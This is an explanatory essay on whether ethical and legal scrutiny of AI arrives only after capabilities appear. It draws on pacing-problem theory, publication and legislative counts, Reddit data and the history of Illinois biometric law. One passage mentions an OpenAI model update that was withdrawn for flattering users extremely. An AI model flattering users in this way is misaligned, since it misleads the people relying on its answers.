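# Does ethical and legal scrutiny of AI arrive only after capability thresholds are crossed?

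## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Since about 2010, computer programs that learn from examples have come to recognise faces, write essays, imitate voices and produce convincing pictures of events that never happened. Each of these abilities raises ethical and legal questions, such as whose photographs the developers used, whether they needed permission to copy books, and who is responsible for a faked video. According to a common account, only a few specialists cared about these questions while the programs worked badly, and the conferences, hearings, lawsuits and statutes followed once the programs became useful.

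People make the same complaint about technology in general. AdExchanger's *AI Is Moving Fast. The Law, Not So Much* reports that Allison Burroughs, a US federal judge, answered "Yes" when someone at a privacy conference in Washington asked her whether technology was outpacing the law. That answer could mean at least two things. The strong form of the claim is that no serious scrutiny comes before the capability. The weak form is that some people write about a technology early, but most of the attention and nearly all of the enforcement come afterwards.

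Margan comes close to the strong form, at least for rules, arguing in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, that innovation always precedes rulemaking and that a pre-emptive rule for something not yet invented is an "oxymoron". The weak form is more common among scholars. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports, in summarising work on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or sound), that the systems spread faster than policy and that many of the risks became apparent only when the systems were already in wide use. Some reject the claim outright, such as Fairfield, who argues in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up and is often far ahead.

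One good counterexample refutes the strong form. The weak form is about proportions, so testing it requires counting cases, which means first deciding what to count and from what date.

### Dating a capability and sorting the scrutiny

A capability threshold is the point at which a system can do something it could not do before. Crossing it can take a decade, so it helps to record three dates. The first is the research demonstration, when a team first shows, usually in a paper, that the capability works. The second is general availability, when people outside the laboratory can first buy the system, download it or log in to it. The third is mass use, when a large part of the public uses the system or is affected by it. A round number of users can mark this date.

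The time between a product's launch and its mass use varies a lot. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Tekla Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years and ChatGPT two months. If 100 million users marks mass use, a legislature could have acted four years after Facebook's launch and still been ahead of it. ChatGPT's two months were too short for any legislature to pass a considered statute.

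Testing the claim also requires a capability specific enough to date, such as picking one stranger's face out of a million photographs. "AI" as a whole has no useful threshold date. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental hazards, lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose names cover a loose group of methods and uses, and warns that arguing over the name hides differences in how the risks arise.

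Scrutiny, meaning ethical or legal attention to a technology, comes in four kinds: early writing by individuals, such as essays, chapters and warnings in journals; organised attention, such as conferences, campaigns and hearings; litigation; and binding rules. These are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. One person can write an essay, but a hearing requires a committee, a lawsuit requires a claimant with a grievance, and a statute requires a majority. Scrutiny leads if it comes before a given step of the threshold and lags if it comes after, and the lead or lag is measured in years.

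Three steps and four kinds make twelve possible comparisons, and there is no reason to expect them all to give the same answer. Climate change shows how much they can differ. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century, and, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. Whether scrutiny of fossil fuels came early or late therefore depends on the kind of scrutiny.

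### Two reasons to expect a delay

The best-known explanation is the pacing problem, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant set out in 2011 and summarized in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outpacing governance and regulation. This happens partly because legislators write statutes for the world as it stands and then leave them unchanged for years, sometimes decades, and partly because lawmaking has slowed. Legislatures can take up only a few issues in a session, agencies must produce more and more analysis before they issue a rule, and a single case can spend years in the courts. In 2001 the appeals court hearing the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft remarked that it was judging conduct six years old, which seemed like an eternity in the computer industry.

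The other, older explanation is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British historian of science David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when society could still steer a technology, not enough is known about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment. Firms have sunk money into the technology, other systems depend on it, and some people have both a reason and the means to resist changing it.

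Writers often treat the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma as the same idea, and some do so deliberately. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who favours light regulation, argues in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that the dilemma restates the pacing problem, with more stress on its social causes and an implied remedy of controlling technologies while they are young. But the two differ, because the pacing problem is about speed and the dilemma is about knowledge and power. A parliament that could pass any law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma. At first its members would not know what to write, and by the time they did, a large industry would be lobbying them. A legislature can face this dilemma even when the technology moves slowly.

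The history of pollution control suggests that a lack of knowledge can delay regulation but is not the only cause of delay. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulators have done fairly well where a new technology causes harm by a familiar route, such as exhaust gases or industrial waste, because chemists can predict what a pollutant will do without understanding everything about the machine that emits it. Yet regulation often lags even in these cases. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone set about cleaning them up. The article attributes such delays mostly to politics.

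The two explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. If pacing is the main problem, courts and legislatures should fall further behind as the technology speeds up, whatever the harm. If Collingridge was right about knowledge, the lag should be shorter for harms that lawyers and regulators already understand, such as fraud, and longer for unfamiliar ones. Neither explanation gives any reason to think that nobody writes or worries about the technology early, so they support the weak form of the claim but not the strong form.

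### The objection that law was there all along

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks much of this discussion starts from an inaccurate description. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she argues that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up, because all conduct is already subject to law. For example, killing someone with a newly invented device is murder. People who complain that law has failed to "keep up" seldom define what keeping up would mean.

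Bennett Moses (2007) takes the point further in a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas*. She observes that the image of a race treats law and technology as if one could measure their progress on the same track, and that nobody has explained why that makes sense. She retells a story in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

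Bennett Moses does not say that new technology leaves the law untroubled. She sorts the real difficulties into four:

- a new activity may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it;
- lawyers may be unsure how an existing rule applies;
- a rule may catch conduct it should leave alone, or miss conduct it should catch;
- the reason for a rule may have disappeared.

Her telex example shows the kind that involves uncertainty. English courts had one rule for when a contract accepted by telephone became binding and another for acceptance by post. A telex message was instantaneous, like a call, and written, like a letter. Until a court chose the telephone rule in 1955, a competent lawyer could only have told a client that the law was unclear. Contract law already existed when telex arrived, but the time until a court decided which rule applied is a lag that one can measure.

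Dickinson (2026) draws a bolder conclusion from the same starting point, arguing in *Law Proofing the Future* that general-purpose law (the law of fraud, negligence, contract and so on) already suits AI, and that special statutes mostly do damage. Dickinson finds that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. This sequence fits the weak form of the claim quite well, but Dickinson disputes whether the late statutes were any use. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked a panel of experts about European AI policy. One respondent dismissed the lag as an old argument and "not universally true", citing the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act as laws written without reference to any particular technology.

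Bennett Moses gives reason to doubt that last defence. She argues that technology-neutral drafting can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot guarantee good results for ones the drafters never imagined. American disability law, as she read it in 2007, protected workers with a present impairment but quite possibly not workers whose genetic test showed a risk of future illness, although the unfairness is much the same. A statute can therefore apply to a new situation from the first day and still fail to protect the person in it. The claim can still be tested, but her objection changes how. For each AI case, one has to ask what existing law already covered, what it left unclear or missed, and how long the gap stayed open.

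### One invented history, three answers

In this invented example, a research group shows in 2012 that software can detect a heart condition from ten seconds of recorded speech. In 2017 a company puts the software on sale, and some insurers buy it. In 2022 phone makers build it in, and it reaches 100 million people. The scrutiny begins in 2010, when a law professor publishes an essay raising concerns about the medical information that voices reveal. Patients' groups start a campaign in 2015, a woman sues an insurer in 2018 for raising her premium after a phone call, and a statute restricting voice diagnosis takes effect in 2021. The table compares the date of each kind of scrutiny with the date of each step in the software's development and spread.

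| Scrutiny | Year | Against research demonstration (2012) | Against general availability (2017) | Against mass use (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early writing | 2010 | 2-year lead | 7-year lead | 12-year lead |
| Organised attention | 2015 | 3-year lag | 2-year lead | 7-year lead |
| Litigation | 2018 | 6-year lag | 1-year lag | 4-year lead |
| Binding rules | 2021 | 9-year lag | 4-year lag | 1-year lead |

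Whether scrutiny came late depends on which date counts as the capability threshold. Three of the four kinds of scrutiny came after the capability appeared in the laboratory, with the statute nine years behind, but all four, including the statute, came before mass use. A critic of the industry can therefore report accurately that scrutiny mostly lagged, and the industry's lawyer can report just as accurately that it led.

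The best date to use depends on the question. General availability is usually the most informative, because people outside the laboratory can be hurt from then on. Insurers, for example, had the software for four years before the statute. The research demonstration matters more for judging whether anyone could have influenced the design. The three steps always come in the same order, so the choice of date does not change the result when scrutiny comes before the demonstration (early) or after mass use (late).

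### Four traps

The 2010 essay turns up because a historian who knew what happened later went looking for it. In a large enough collection of journals, novels and conference talks, a historian can find an early description of almost anything. Historians could search more fairly by setting their terms beforehand and also collecting warnings about devices that never arrived. They would then check whether anyone at the time cited the essay or acted on it.

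When counting papers, it is easy to mistake the number that discuss ethics for their share of the field. Suppose researchers published 1,000 papers on voice diagnosis in 2013, of which 20 discussed ethics, and 20,000 in 2021, of which 200 did. The number of ethics papers would have grown tenfold while their share fell from 2% to 1%. The number gives some idea of how many people were working on the problem, but we need the share to judge whether the field had become more concerned, and in this example it had become less concerned.

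Dating the threshold after the fact can make the claim true by construction. If a historian dates the capability from the year newspapers noticed it, public scrutiny cannot come first, because the newspaper coverage is part of that scrutiny. A less obvious way to make the same mistake is to find a 2018 lawsuit and then decide that the software became "really" usable in 2017. Historians can avoid this by choosing a rule that doesn't mention scrutiny, such as the first published result above a stated accuracy or the first day outsiders could get the product, and applying it to every case, including those that count against the claim.

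An old law may also happen to cover a new AI capability. Suppose the woman in 2018 sued under a health-privacy statute from 2004. If that statute counts as a binding rule on voice diagnosis, the law came eight years before the research demonstration. By the same reasoning, laws against theft and fraud predate every AI system, and the weak form of the claim fails before anyone has examined a case. But leaving out the old statute altogether would ignore Bennett Moses, so it makes sense to record both dates. The 2004 date shows that some legal protection existed. Attention begins in 2018, when somebody thinks to use the statute, because nobody drafting it had voice software in mind.

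### What would count for and against

Whether the strong form holds depends largely on what counts as "serious" scrutiny. If any essay counts, a patient search through old journals will always turn up a counterexample, but it will mean very little. It seems fairer to require at least organised attention before general availability. By that standard, the strong form already fails for technology at large. In the early 1970s, biologists halted some of the first experiments in recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) while experts assessed the danger. They were worried about the research itself, well before there was any product. Whether AI has a similar case remains an open question.

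To support the weak form, a pattern must hold across cases that were not chosen for their scandals. Lawsuits and binding rules would have to arrive repeatedly after general availability, and the share of attention would have to be small before that date and clearly larger after it. Rules that came even after mass use would be the most persuasive evidence. Rules written for a specific capability and in force before the public could use it would count against the weak form, as would a share of attention that hardly changed when the capability arrived. Old statutes that settled the first disputes promptly and adequately would also count against it, because there would have been little need for a new rule.

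Attention might also stay flat for years after a system becomes available and then jump in the month of a scandal. This result would fit neither side well, because scrutiny would have come after the capability, but the capability would explain very little about the timing.

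## What counts of papers, hearings, incidents and laws show

If scrutiny follows capability, AI researchers should have written more about ethics as their systems improved. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) checked this in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*. They searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals in AI, robotics and computing, and gave yearly results from 1981 to 2017. They looked for 28 words, including "ethics", "privacy", "accountability", "law", "unemployment" and "racist", and removed by hand the titles that used a word in another sense. They dropped "control" from the list because robotics papers nearly always use it for the systems that steer a machine. For comparison, they searched for long-standing AI terms such as "reasoning" and "planning", and for fashionable ones such as "deep learning", the training of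 many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI.

Ethics terms rarely appear in paper titles at the leading AI and robotics conferences, never averaging more than about 12 matches per 1,000 titles in any five-year period. The fashionable terms became more common from the early 2010s, but the ethics terms did not rise substantially with them.

Matches at the four main AI conferences rose from 11 in 2011 to 23 in 2017, but this doesn't show that concern doubled, because at least two of the conferences also grew. At AAAI, matches rose from six to eight while their rate fell from 19 per 1,000 titles to 10, because the conference had grown so much. At IJCAI, matches nearly doubled and the rate barely changed.

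The word list includes "security" and "fool" but not "fairness", "transparency" or "explainability", which later became standard labels for this kind of work, so it probably misses some of the growth in the last few years. It also seems to pick up text that isn't about ethics. One group of engineering journals scores far above the rest in almost every year, with a peak in 1992, and specialists in neural networks and fuzzy logic are unlikely to have been most concerned about ethics that year.

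Searching only titles is the weaker objection to the count by Prates and colleagues. Where they also had abstracts, an ethics word in the abstract appeared in the title 11.5% of the time, against 8.7% for other keywords. Titles therefore understate ethics less than other topics, and a full search of abstracts would have widened the gap between them. A stronger objection, which Prates and colleagues raise themselves, is that they counted only the main conference programmes, while researchers with a new worry often start with a workshop.

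Even with these allowances, deep learning had been improving quickly for about five years by 2017, and the main conferences had hardly reacted. That fits the weak form of the claim, since attention came after the research demonstration or not at all. It also suggests that laboratory progress alone attracts little attention.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) continued the series in the *2021 AI Index Report*, part of its yearly collection of AI statistics, with data from the same three researchers. The report found that the number of papers with ethics words in their titles had grown since 2015, while the average number per conference stayed low.

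### More papers, same share

The newer figures start in 2019, so they allow a comparison of the years before and after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release came so late in the year that 2022 can count as the last year before it. The table gives the main series from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Series | What it counts | Up to 2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
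| Responsible-AI papers | Accepted papers at six conferences | 329 (2019), 696 (2022) | 992 (2023), 1,521 (2025) |
| Share of all papers | Four general AI conferences | About 8% (2019) | About 8% (2025) |
| Congressional attention | Witnesses at AI hearings | 5 (2017), 18 (2022) | 131 (2023), 102 (2025) |
| State laws | Enacted bills containing "artificial intelligence" | Under 10 (2020) | 150 (2025) |
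| Federal regulations | Agency rules and executive orders | 1 (2016) | 58 (2025) |
| AI incidents | Entries in the AI Incident Database | Under 100 a year until 2022 | 233 (2024), 362 (2025) |

"Responsible AI" here means work on privacy, fairness, transparency, or security and safety. The number of these papers grew 2.1-fold in the three years before ChatGPT and 2.2-fold in the three years after, or about 28% and then 30% a year. The growth rate barely changed, but the later increase looks much more dramatic on a chart with a linear scale because it was 825 papers, compared with 367 in the earlier period.

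Growth varies more from year to year. The count grew by 49% in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the jump from 8% growth in 2022 to 43% in 2023 isn't enough to show that ChatGPT was the cause.

The share of papers on responsible AI shows even less reaction than the count. These papers made up between 7.6% and 8% of the programme at each of the four general conferences in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes that proportion as flat since 2019. AAAI is an exception, as its share was around 13% in 2024 before it fell back. If the count doubled while the share stayed the same, the conferences must have roughly doubled in size. AI research had already been growing for years. According to Stanford HAI's 2021 report, the number of AI papers posted to the main preprint server rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020.

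A defender of the claim could argue that the 8% understates the growth, because ethics researchers now have conferences of their own. The six-conference count includes two of them, AIES and FAccT, where responsible-AI papers make up 55% and 67% of the programme. Someone who would once have sent a paper on biased hiring software to a general conference may now send it to FAccT. That may be happening, but it would take a large diversion of papers starting in 2023 to hide a real jump in the share.

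The two series cannot be combined to show that ethics rose from about 1% of papers in 2017 to 8% in 2019. The 8% includes papers on fairness and explainability, terms that Prates and colleagues did not search for, so most of the increase could come from the change of definition. The newer series also starts in 2019, so it cannot show whether the share rose in the years before.

The mix of topics changed more than the total number of papers. Between 2023 and 2024, papers on security and safety rose from 276 to 521 and papers on fairness from 212 to 408, while papers on privacy and on transparency declined. New capabilities may have more effect on which problems researchers worry about than on the number of researchers who are worried.

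### The jump in Congress

The pattern for politicians is very different. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 18 witnesses appeared at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023.

Statisticians distinguish two ways an event can change a series. In a level jump, the series steps up at once and then continues at its old rate. In a change of slope, the series starts to climb faster or slower, without a step. If the series follows the line y = a + bt before an event at time T, it follows y = a + bt + c + d(t − T) afterwards, where c is the level jump and d is the change of slope. For a count that grows by a percentage each year, statisticians apply the formula to its logarithm.

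For the responsible-AI papers, c and d are both close to zero. For the witnesses, c is very large and d is, if anything, negative, since the number had fallen to 102 by 2025. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, an average of about 29% a year, with ups and downs in between. As a rough projection, Congress would have heard about 23 witnesses in 2023 and 39 in 2025 at that rate.

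If attention grew gradually as the technology spread, the slope should change. A step within a single year suggests a specific event, most obviously the release of ChatGPT. Stanford HAI makes the same connection, noting that growth accelerated as generative AI tools became mainstream in late 2022.

But in March 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Stanford HAI reported that people had a hard time telling AI-made text, audio and images from human-made ones in some limited uses. Congress heard only 18 witnesses on AI in all of 2022. The main change between 2021 and 2023 was that many more people had tried such a system themselves. The hearings came at least two years after the research demonstration, but within about a year of mass use.

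Congress was already discussing AI before then. Mentions of it in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 Congresses. But a mention is a weak sign of scrutiny, since the count would also include a member's praise for a robotics firm back home.

Counting witnesses has a similar problem. One hearing with ten witnesses counts the same as five hearings with two each, and many of the hearings had little to do with ethics. Of the 283 AI witnesses the House of Representatives heard between 2017 and 2025, 38 spoke at hearings on privacy and legal questions or on risks to users and their rights. Another 49 spoke about national security and defence, 36 about finance and the economy, and 60 about AI governance in general. Industry's share of all witnesses rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, so a good part of the new attention went to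 hearing from AI companies.

### Laws that restrict and laws that don't

Binding rules fit the weak form best. State legislatures enacted fewer than 10 AI-related bills in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The number of federal AI regulations rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. General growth can explain the increase in papers, but it cannot explain this one. The states did not pass fifteen times as many laws overall in 2025 as in 2020, so AI's share of legislation must have risen.

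How much the number of state AI laws rose is less certain, because Stanford HAI counts a state bill only if the enacted text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". A 2019 law restricting face-matching cameras or faked campaign videos would not be counted if it didn't use those words. As AI became a more common topic, drafters had more reason to include the phrase, so the count would have risen somewhat even if legislators had passed the same number of laws about the same technologies. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the filter probably captures only part of state policy. The count also leaves out the general law of fraud, negligence and contract, which Bennett Moses would include.

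State AI legislation is also concentrated. California enacted 20 of the 150 bills in 2025 and has enacted 62 since 2016, more than twice as many as any other state. Missouri and Rhode Island have enacted none.

Some of the laws counted protect AI from regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) affirms a right to own and use computing resources, including AI tools, and limits the state's power to restrict that right. This problem is larger in the federal count because it includes executive orders, and the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 regulations in 2025. One of them replaced the previous administration's order on safe and trustworthy AI and told agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under it. Another promotes exports of American AI. Each counts as one AI regulation, just as a new safety duty would. The rise from 1 to 58 shows that AI had become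 important to the federal government, but the regulations that tighten oversight would have to be separated from the rest before the count could be used as evidence of stricter oversight.

### Incidents and the people who record them

Incidents are harms or near-harms, not scrutiny themselves, but visible harm could prompt scrutiny. The AI Incident Database, in which human editors review and record such cases, has fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

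The database opened only in 2020, so somebody had to go back and look for every earlier incident in it, and a minor failure in 2013 was less likely to be found than the same failure in 2023. The effect shows in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022), an early analysis that classified 150 incidents dated from 2010 to 2021. The yearly count rises to a peak in 2016, falls until 2019 and reaches its maximum in 2020. The paper links the 2016 peak to fast technical progress that year, such as the victory of Google's AlphaGo program over a champion Go player. But progress continued in 2017, and it seems unlikely that AI systems did less harm as more people used them. A simpler explanation is that the early contributors remembered the famous failures of 2016, and that from 2020 they recorded new ones as they happened.

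The editors also depend on journalists. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) points out that many of the database's sources are newspaper articles. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, more incidents enter the database, whether or not AI has become more harmful. Coverage had been growing for some time. The paper cites five studies that found a sharp increase, four of them published between 2017 and 2020. Most research on AI in the news, however, looks at coverage in general and seldom at risks. The paper's own sample runs from January 2022 to October 2024, but the analysis compares countries and political leanings, so it does not show whether risks took up a larger share of coverage after ChatGPT.

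In a survey of business leaders, which doesn't depend on newspaper reports, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Entries in the database rose by 55% over the same period. Things may still have got worse for the affected organisations, since the share of them with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey leaves out China, and it misses much of what the database covers because most people harmed by a faked video or a chatbot don't work for the firm that made it. Still, the survey is a reason not to treat the growth in database entries as the growth rate of harm.

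### Growth that started too early

The number of papers on a subject can also grow for reasons that have little to do with the subject itself. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces academic writing on whether AI systems and robots deserve moral or legal consideration. This is a useful test case because the writing grew even though no machine had been shown to have the capability that would settle the question, the ability to feel. The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, several papers on legal rights followed in the 1980s, and publications grew exponentially from some time between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s.

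Harris considered whether technical progress explained the growth of the literature on AI rights and found that the dates fit poorly. Computing power had been growing exponentially for decades before the literature began to grow quickly, and installations of industrial robots grew only linearly during the 2010s. News stories fit no better, since the first one that several authors mention dates from 2006, when the growth had probably begun. A general rise in academic publishing may explain part of the growth, but Harris is cautious about this because a rough year-by-year search of Google Scholar produced a curve quite unlike the one for AI rights. Influential authors and the gradual spread of AI probably contributed as well.

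The early papers clearly came before a capability, but they are weak evidence against the strong form. The stricter test requires organised attention, and nobody organised anything around these papers. Several of the 1980s papers did not cite one another and went largely unnoticed for years.

### Users who stopped raising the question

All these series concern professionals. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary users, through 137,154 posts written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The researchers used software to find recurring themes and a language model to label each post. They then tracked each theme's share of daily posts rather than its count, because the number of posts varied so much from day to day.

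The share of posts about ethical, legal or copyright concerns fell from 2.3% in January 2023 to 0.7% in November 2025. Over that period the models became far more capable and ChatGPT's audience grew towards a billion people. If capability and use were enough to produce concern, the share should have risen.

The share of posts about privacy, by contrast, rose from 0.8% to 2.6%, although the fitted trend rose less, by about 70%. Dai and colleagues link this to users sharing more personal information and using the product for more intimate purposes. Posts about the wider social impacts and risks of AI stayed at about 4.5%. As with the conference papers, the topics of concern changed more than the amount of concern.

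People tend to post about what strikes them as new or upsetting, so a falling share may mean users got used to the copyright question, not that they considered it settled. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and better educated than the general population. The forum opened the day after ChatGPT's release, so the study has no earlier data and can show how attention develops once a product is out, but not whether the product created it.

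The same data show unusually precisely when one new worry began to grow. Dai and colleagues fitted lines that could bend, but not jump, at the dates of twelve major model releases. The lines for posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both bend upwards at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They calculate that someone monitoring the forum could have detected the growth by October 2024. Wide public discussion of the model's behaviour began only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter users extremely.

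The flattery scandal was a focusing event, a sudden and visible failure that puts an issue on the political agenda, and it came almost a year after the release. Utah had already enacted a law on mental health chatbots in March 2025, a month before the scandal. The law requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbids the sale of users' personal health data. California's law on companion chatbots followed in October, after a widely reported teenage suicide and lawsuits against the companies. Utah's law therefore preceded the public argument, but it came about ten months after the release and two years after the first forum posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist, in March 2023.

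## Face recognition and the ethics of datasets

The Illinois *Biometric Information Privacy Act* of 2008 is a good candidate for a binding rule that came before the AI capability it restricts. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Act over a feature it had not yet released when the legislature voted. Stanford HAI's count of state AI laws could not have included the Act, because its text includes the words "face geometry" but not "artificial intelligence".

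### Rules about records

Research on face recognition began before any of the relevant laws existed. In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, wrote a program that compared a suspect's photograph with a book of mugshots. It used the distances between facial features and processed about 40 pictures an hour, as Raji and Fried (2021) recount in *About Face*, a history of how researchers have tested face recognition.

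Nine years later an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973). The committee was worried about the files that agencies and companies had begun to keep on computers. One of its principles was that people should be able to stop information collected about them for one purpose from being used for another. People who find their holiday photographs in a face database make much the same complaint. Congress wrote the principles into law in 1974, but only for federal agencies.

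The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive also covered companies. They needed a legal basis for using information about any identifiable person, and each member state had to have an authority to supervise them. These rules could cover a photograph of an identifiable person, but the directive did not list biometric data (measurements of the body that identify someone) among the sensitive kinds that need extra protection. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation, has included biometric data in that list since 2018.

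These early rules were written for records in general. If scrutiny begins when somebody thinks to apply an old rule to a new technology, neither text counts as scrutiny of face recognition. But a European who objected to a face database in 2000 already had a law to cite. Companies were selling face recognition by then, although a change of lighting or a pair of glasses could defeat it.

### A bankruptcy in Illinois

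Pay By Touch, which started in 2002, ran the largest fingerprint-scanning system in Illinois. Shoppers linked their financial accounts to a fingerprint and paid by touching a sensor. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2007 and sold its database, according to *BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, a 2023 paper from Littler, a law firm that represents employers.

On 30 May 2008, Representative Kathleen Ryg told the Illinois House of Representatives that thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were wondering what would become of their biometric and financial data (*Transcription Debate*, 2008). The House passed her bill without further debate, 113 to 0. The ACLU of Illinois says in *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* that it led the initiative.

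Under the Act, before a private company collects a person's biometric identifier, it must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get their written release. It may not sell the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying it. Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

Legislators could write these rules about consent and storage without predicting how anyone would misuse a face scan. In a finding added while the bill was going through, they admitted that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known". Illinois passed the law despite this kind of ignorance, which Collingridge says makes it hard to justify acting early.

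The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) also covered public agencies when Senator Terry Link introduced it in February, though it exempted those investigating crimes from the consent rule. By the time the House voted in May, the bill's sponsors had removed public agencies, and the final Act also exempts state and local government contractors. The legislators referred government use to a 27-member study committee. Its report was due before 1 January 2009, and its members had to be appointed four months before the report. The appointment deadline had already passed when the Act took effect on 3 October 2008.

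Lincoln Daily News' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois' strongest-in-nation biometric* describes the technologies the Act guarded against as "mostly the stuff of science fiction" in 2008. This was true of software that could recognise a stranger in a snapshot, but shoppers in Illinois had been paying by fingerprint for years. The Act was a late response to a focusing event where fingerprints were concerned, and it was early for faces only because its drafters also listed the other identifiers they could think of.

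### From hired sitters to scraped photographs

While the Act was going through the legislature, researchers were changing how they collected face images. Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, with about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. One US government test collection contains 14.4 million of the people, and one 2018 dataset contains 50 million of the images.

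In the early decades of face recognition, researchers hired models and photographers, arranged the lighting and labelled each picture by hand. The US government spent $6.5 million on FERET, the first large collection. Its photographers held 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996, and the collection grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. If all the money went into the pictures, each cost about $460.

Systems that learned from posed portraits did badly on ordinary photographs, so in 2007, seven years before the technical breakthrough, another group collected more than 13,000 pictures from the web for a dataset called Labeled Faces in the Wild. Other researchers then took images from Google, YouTube and Flickr, often without the consent of the people in them. Researchers at first gave up on consent because they wanted more varied pictures, and the demand for enormous numbers came later.

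That demand came with deep learning. In 2014 Facebook researchers published a system that learned from four million images of more than 4,000 people, taken from Facebook profiles. At FERET's prices, that many pictures would have cost about $1.8 billion. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Guessing would score about 50%. The error rate fell by more than a quarter, from roughly 3.6% to 2.65%.

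Taigman and colleagues claim only that DeepFace came close to human performance, though Raji and Fried write at one point that it did better than humans. Their result also did not show that a computer could find a stranger in a crowd. If a program wrongly matches 1% of pairs of different people, comparing one photograph with a million others will produce about 10,000 wrong faces. NIST, the US standards agency, announced that face recognition had become twenty times better at searching databases between 2014 and 2018, reaching a failure rate of 0.2%. So 2014 is a reasonable date for the research demonstration of near-human matching, but it is probably a little early for searching large databases.

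### Seven quiet years

According to Littler, hardly anyone used the Illinois Act before 2015, when lawyers filed the first few class actions. The early defendants included Facebook, which by 2011 was suggesting names for the people in its users' photographs. The Act excludes "photographs" from its definition of a biometric identifier, and Facebook argued that this also excluded face measurements that software takes from photographs. A federal judge rejected that argument in 2016. This was the kind of uncertainty Bennett Moses describes, and the first answer came eight years after the Act passed.

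Facebook settled the Illinois suit for $650 million, and a judge approved the deal in 2021. Later that year the company announced that it would switch off its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Regulators elsewhere had questioned the feature for years, so the suit was probably only part of the reason.

The Act sat unused until Facebook became a target, although there were other possible targets from the day it took effect. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the White Castle hamburger chain, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act required it to. Many other employers used fingerprint scanners to record when staff started and finished work. They were also breaking the Act, or at least risking a lawsuit under it, and nobody sued them either.

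Lawyers began to notice the Act, probably in part because Facebook, a wealthy company, was using face recognition that affected millions of Illinois residents. Then in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue over a violation even if they had suffered no further harm, and the number of suits rose sharply. Many of them concerned fingerprints. The new capability may have drawn lawyers to the Act, but the ruling seems to have had a greater effect on the pace of litigation.

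Texas passed a similar law in 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The first case came in 2022, against Facebook's parent company Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion two years later. The law had gone unused in court for 13 years, about twice as long as the Illinois law. Two states are too few to prove anything, but the comparison suggests that an early law needs someone with a reason to enforce it.

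### Errors by skin type and sex

Researchers had raised concerns about biased face recognition before DeepFace. A 2012 study found that systems used by US police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. A 2016 investigation found that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites both but drew far more attention than either.

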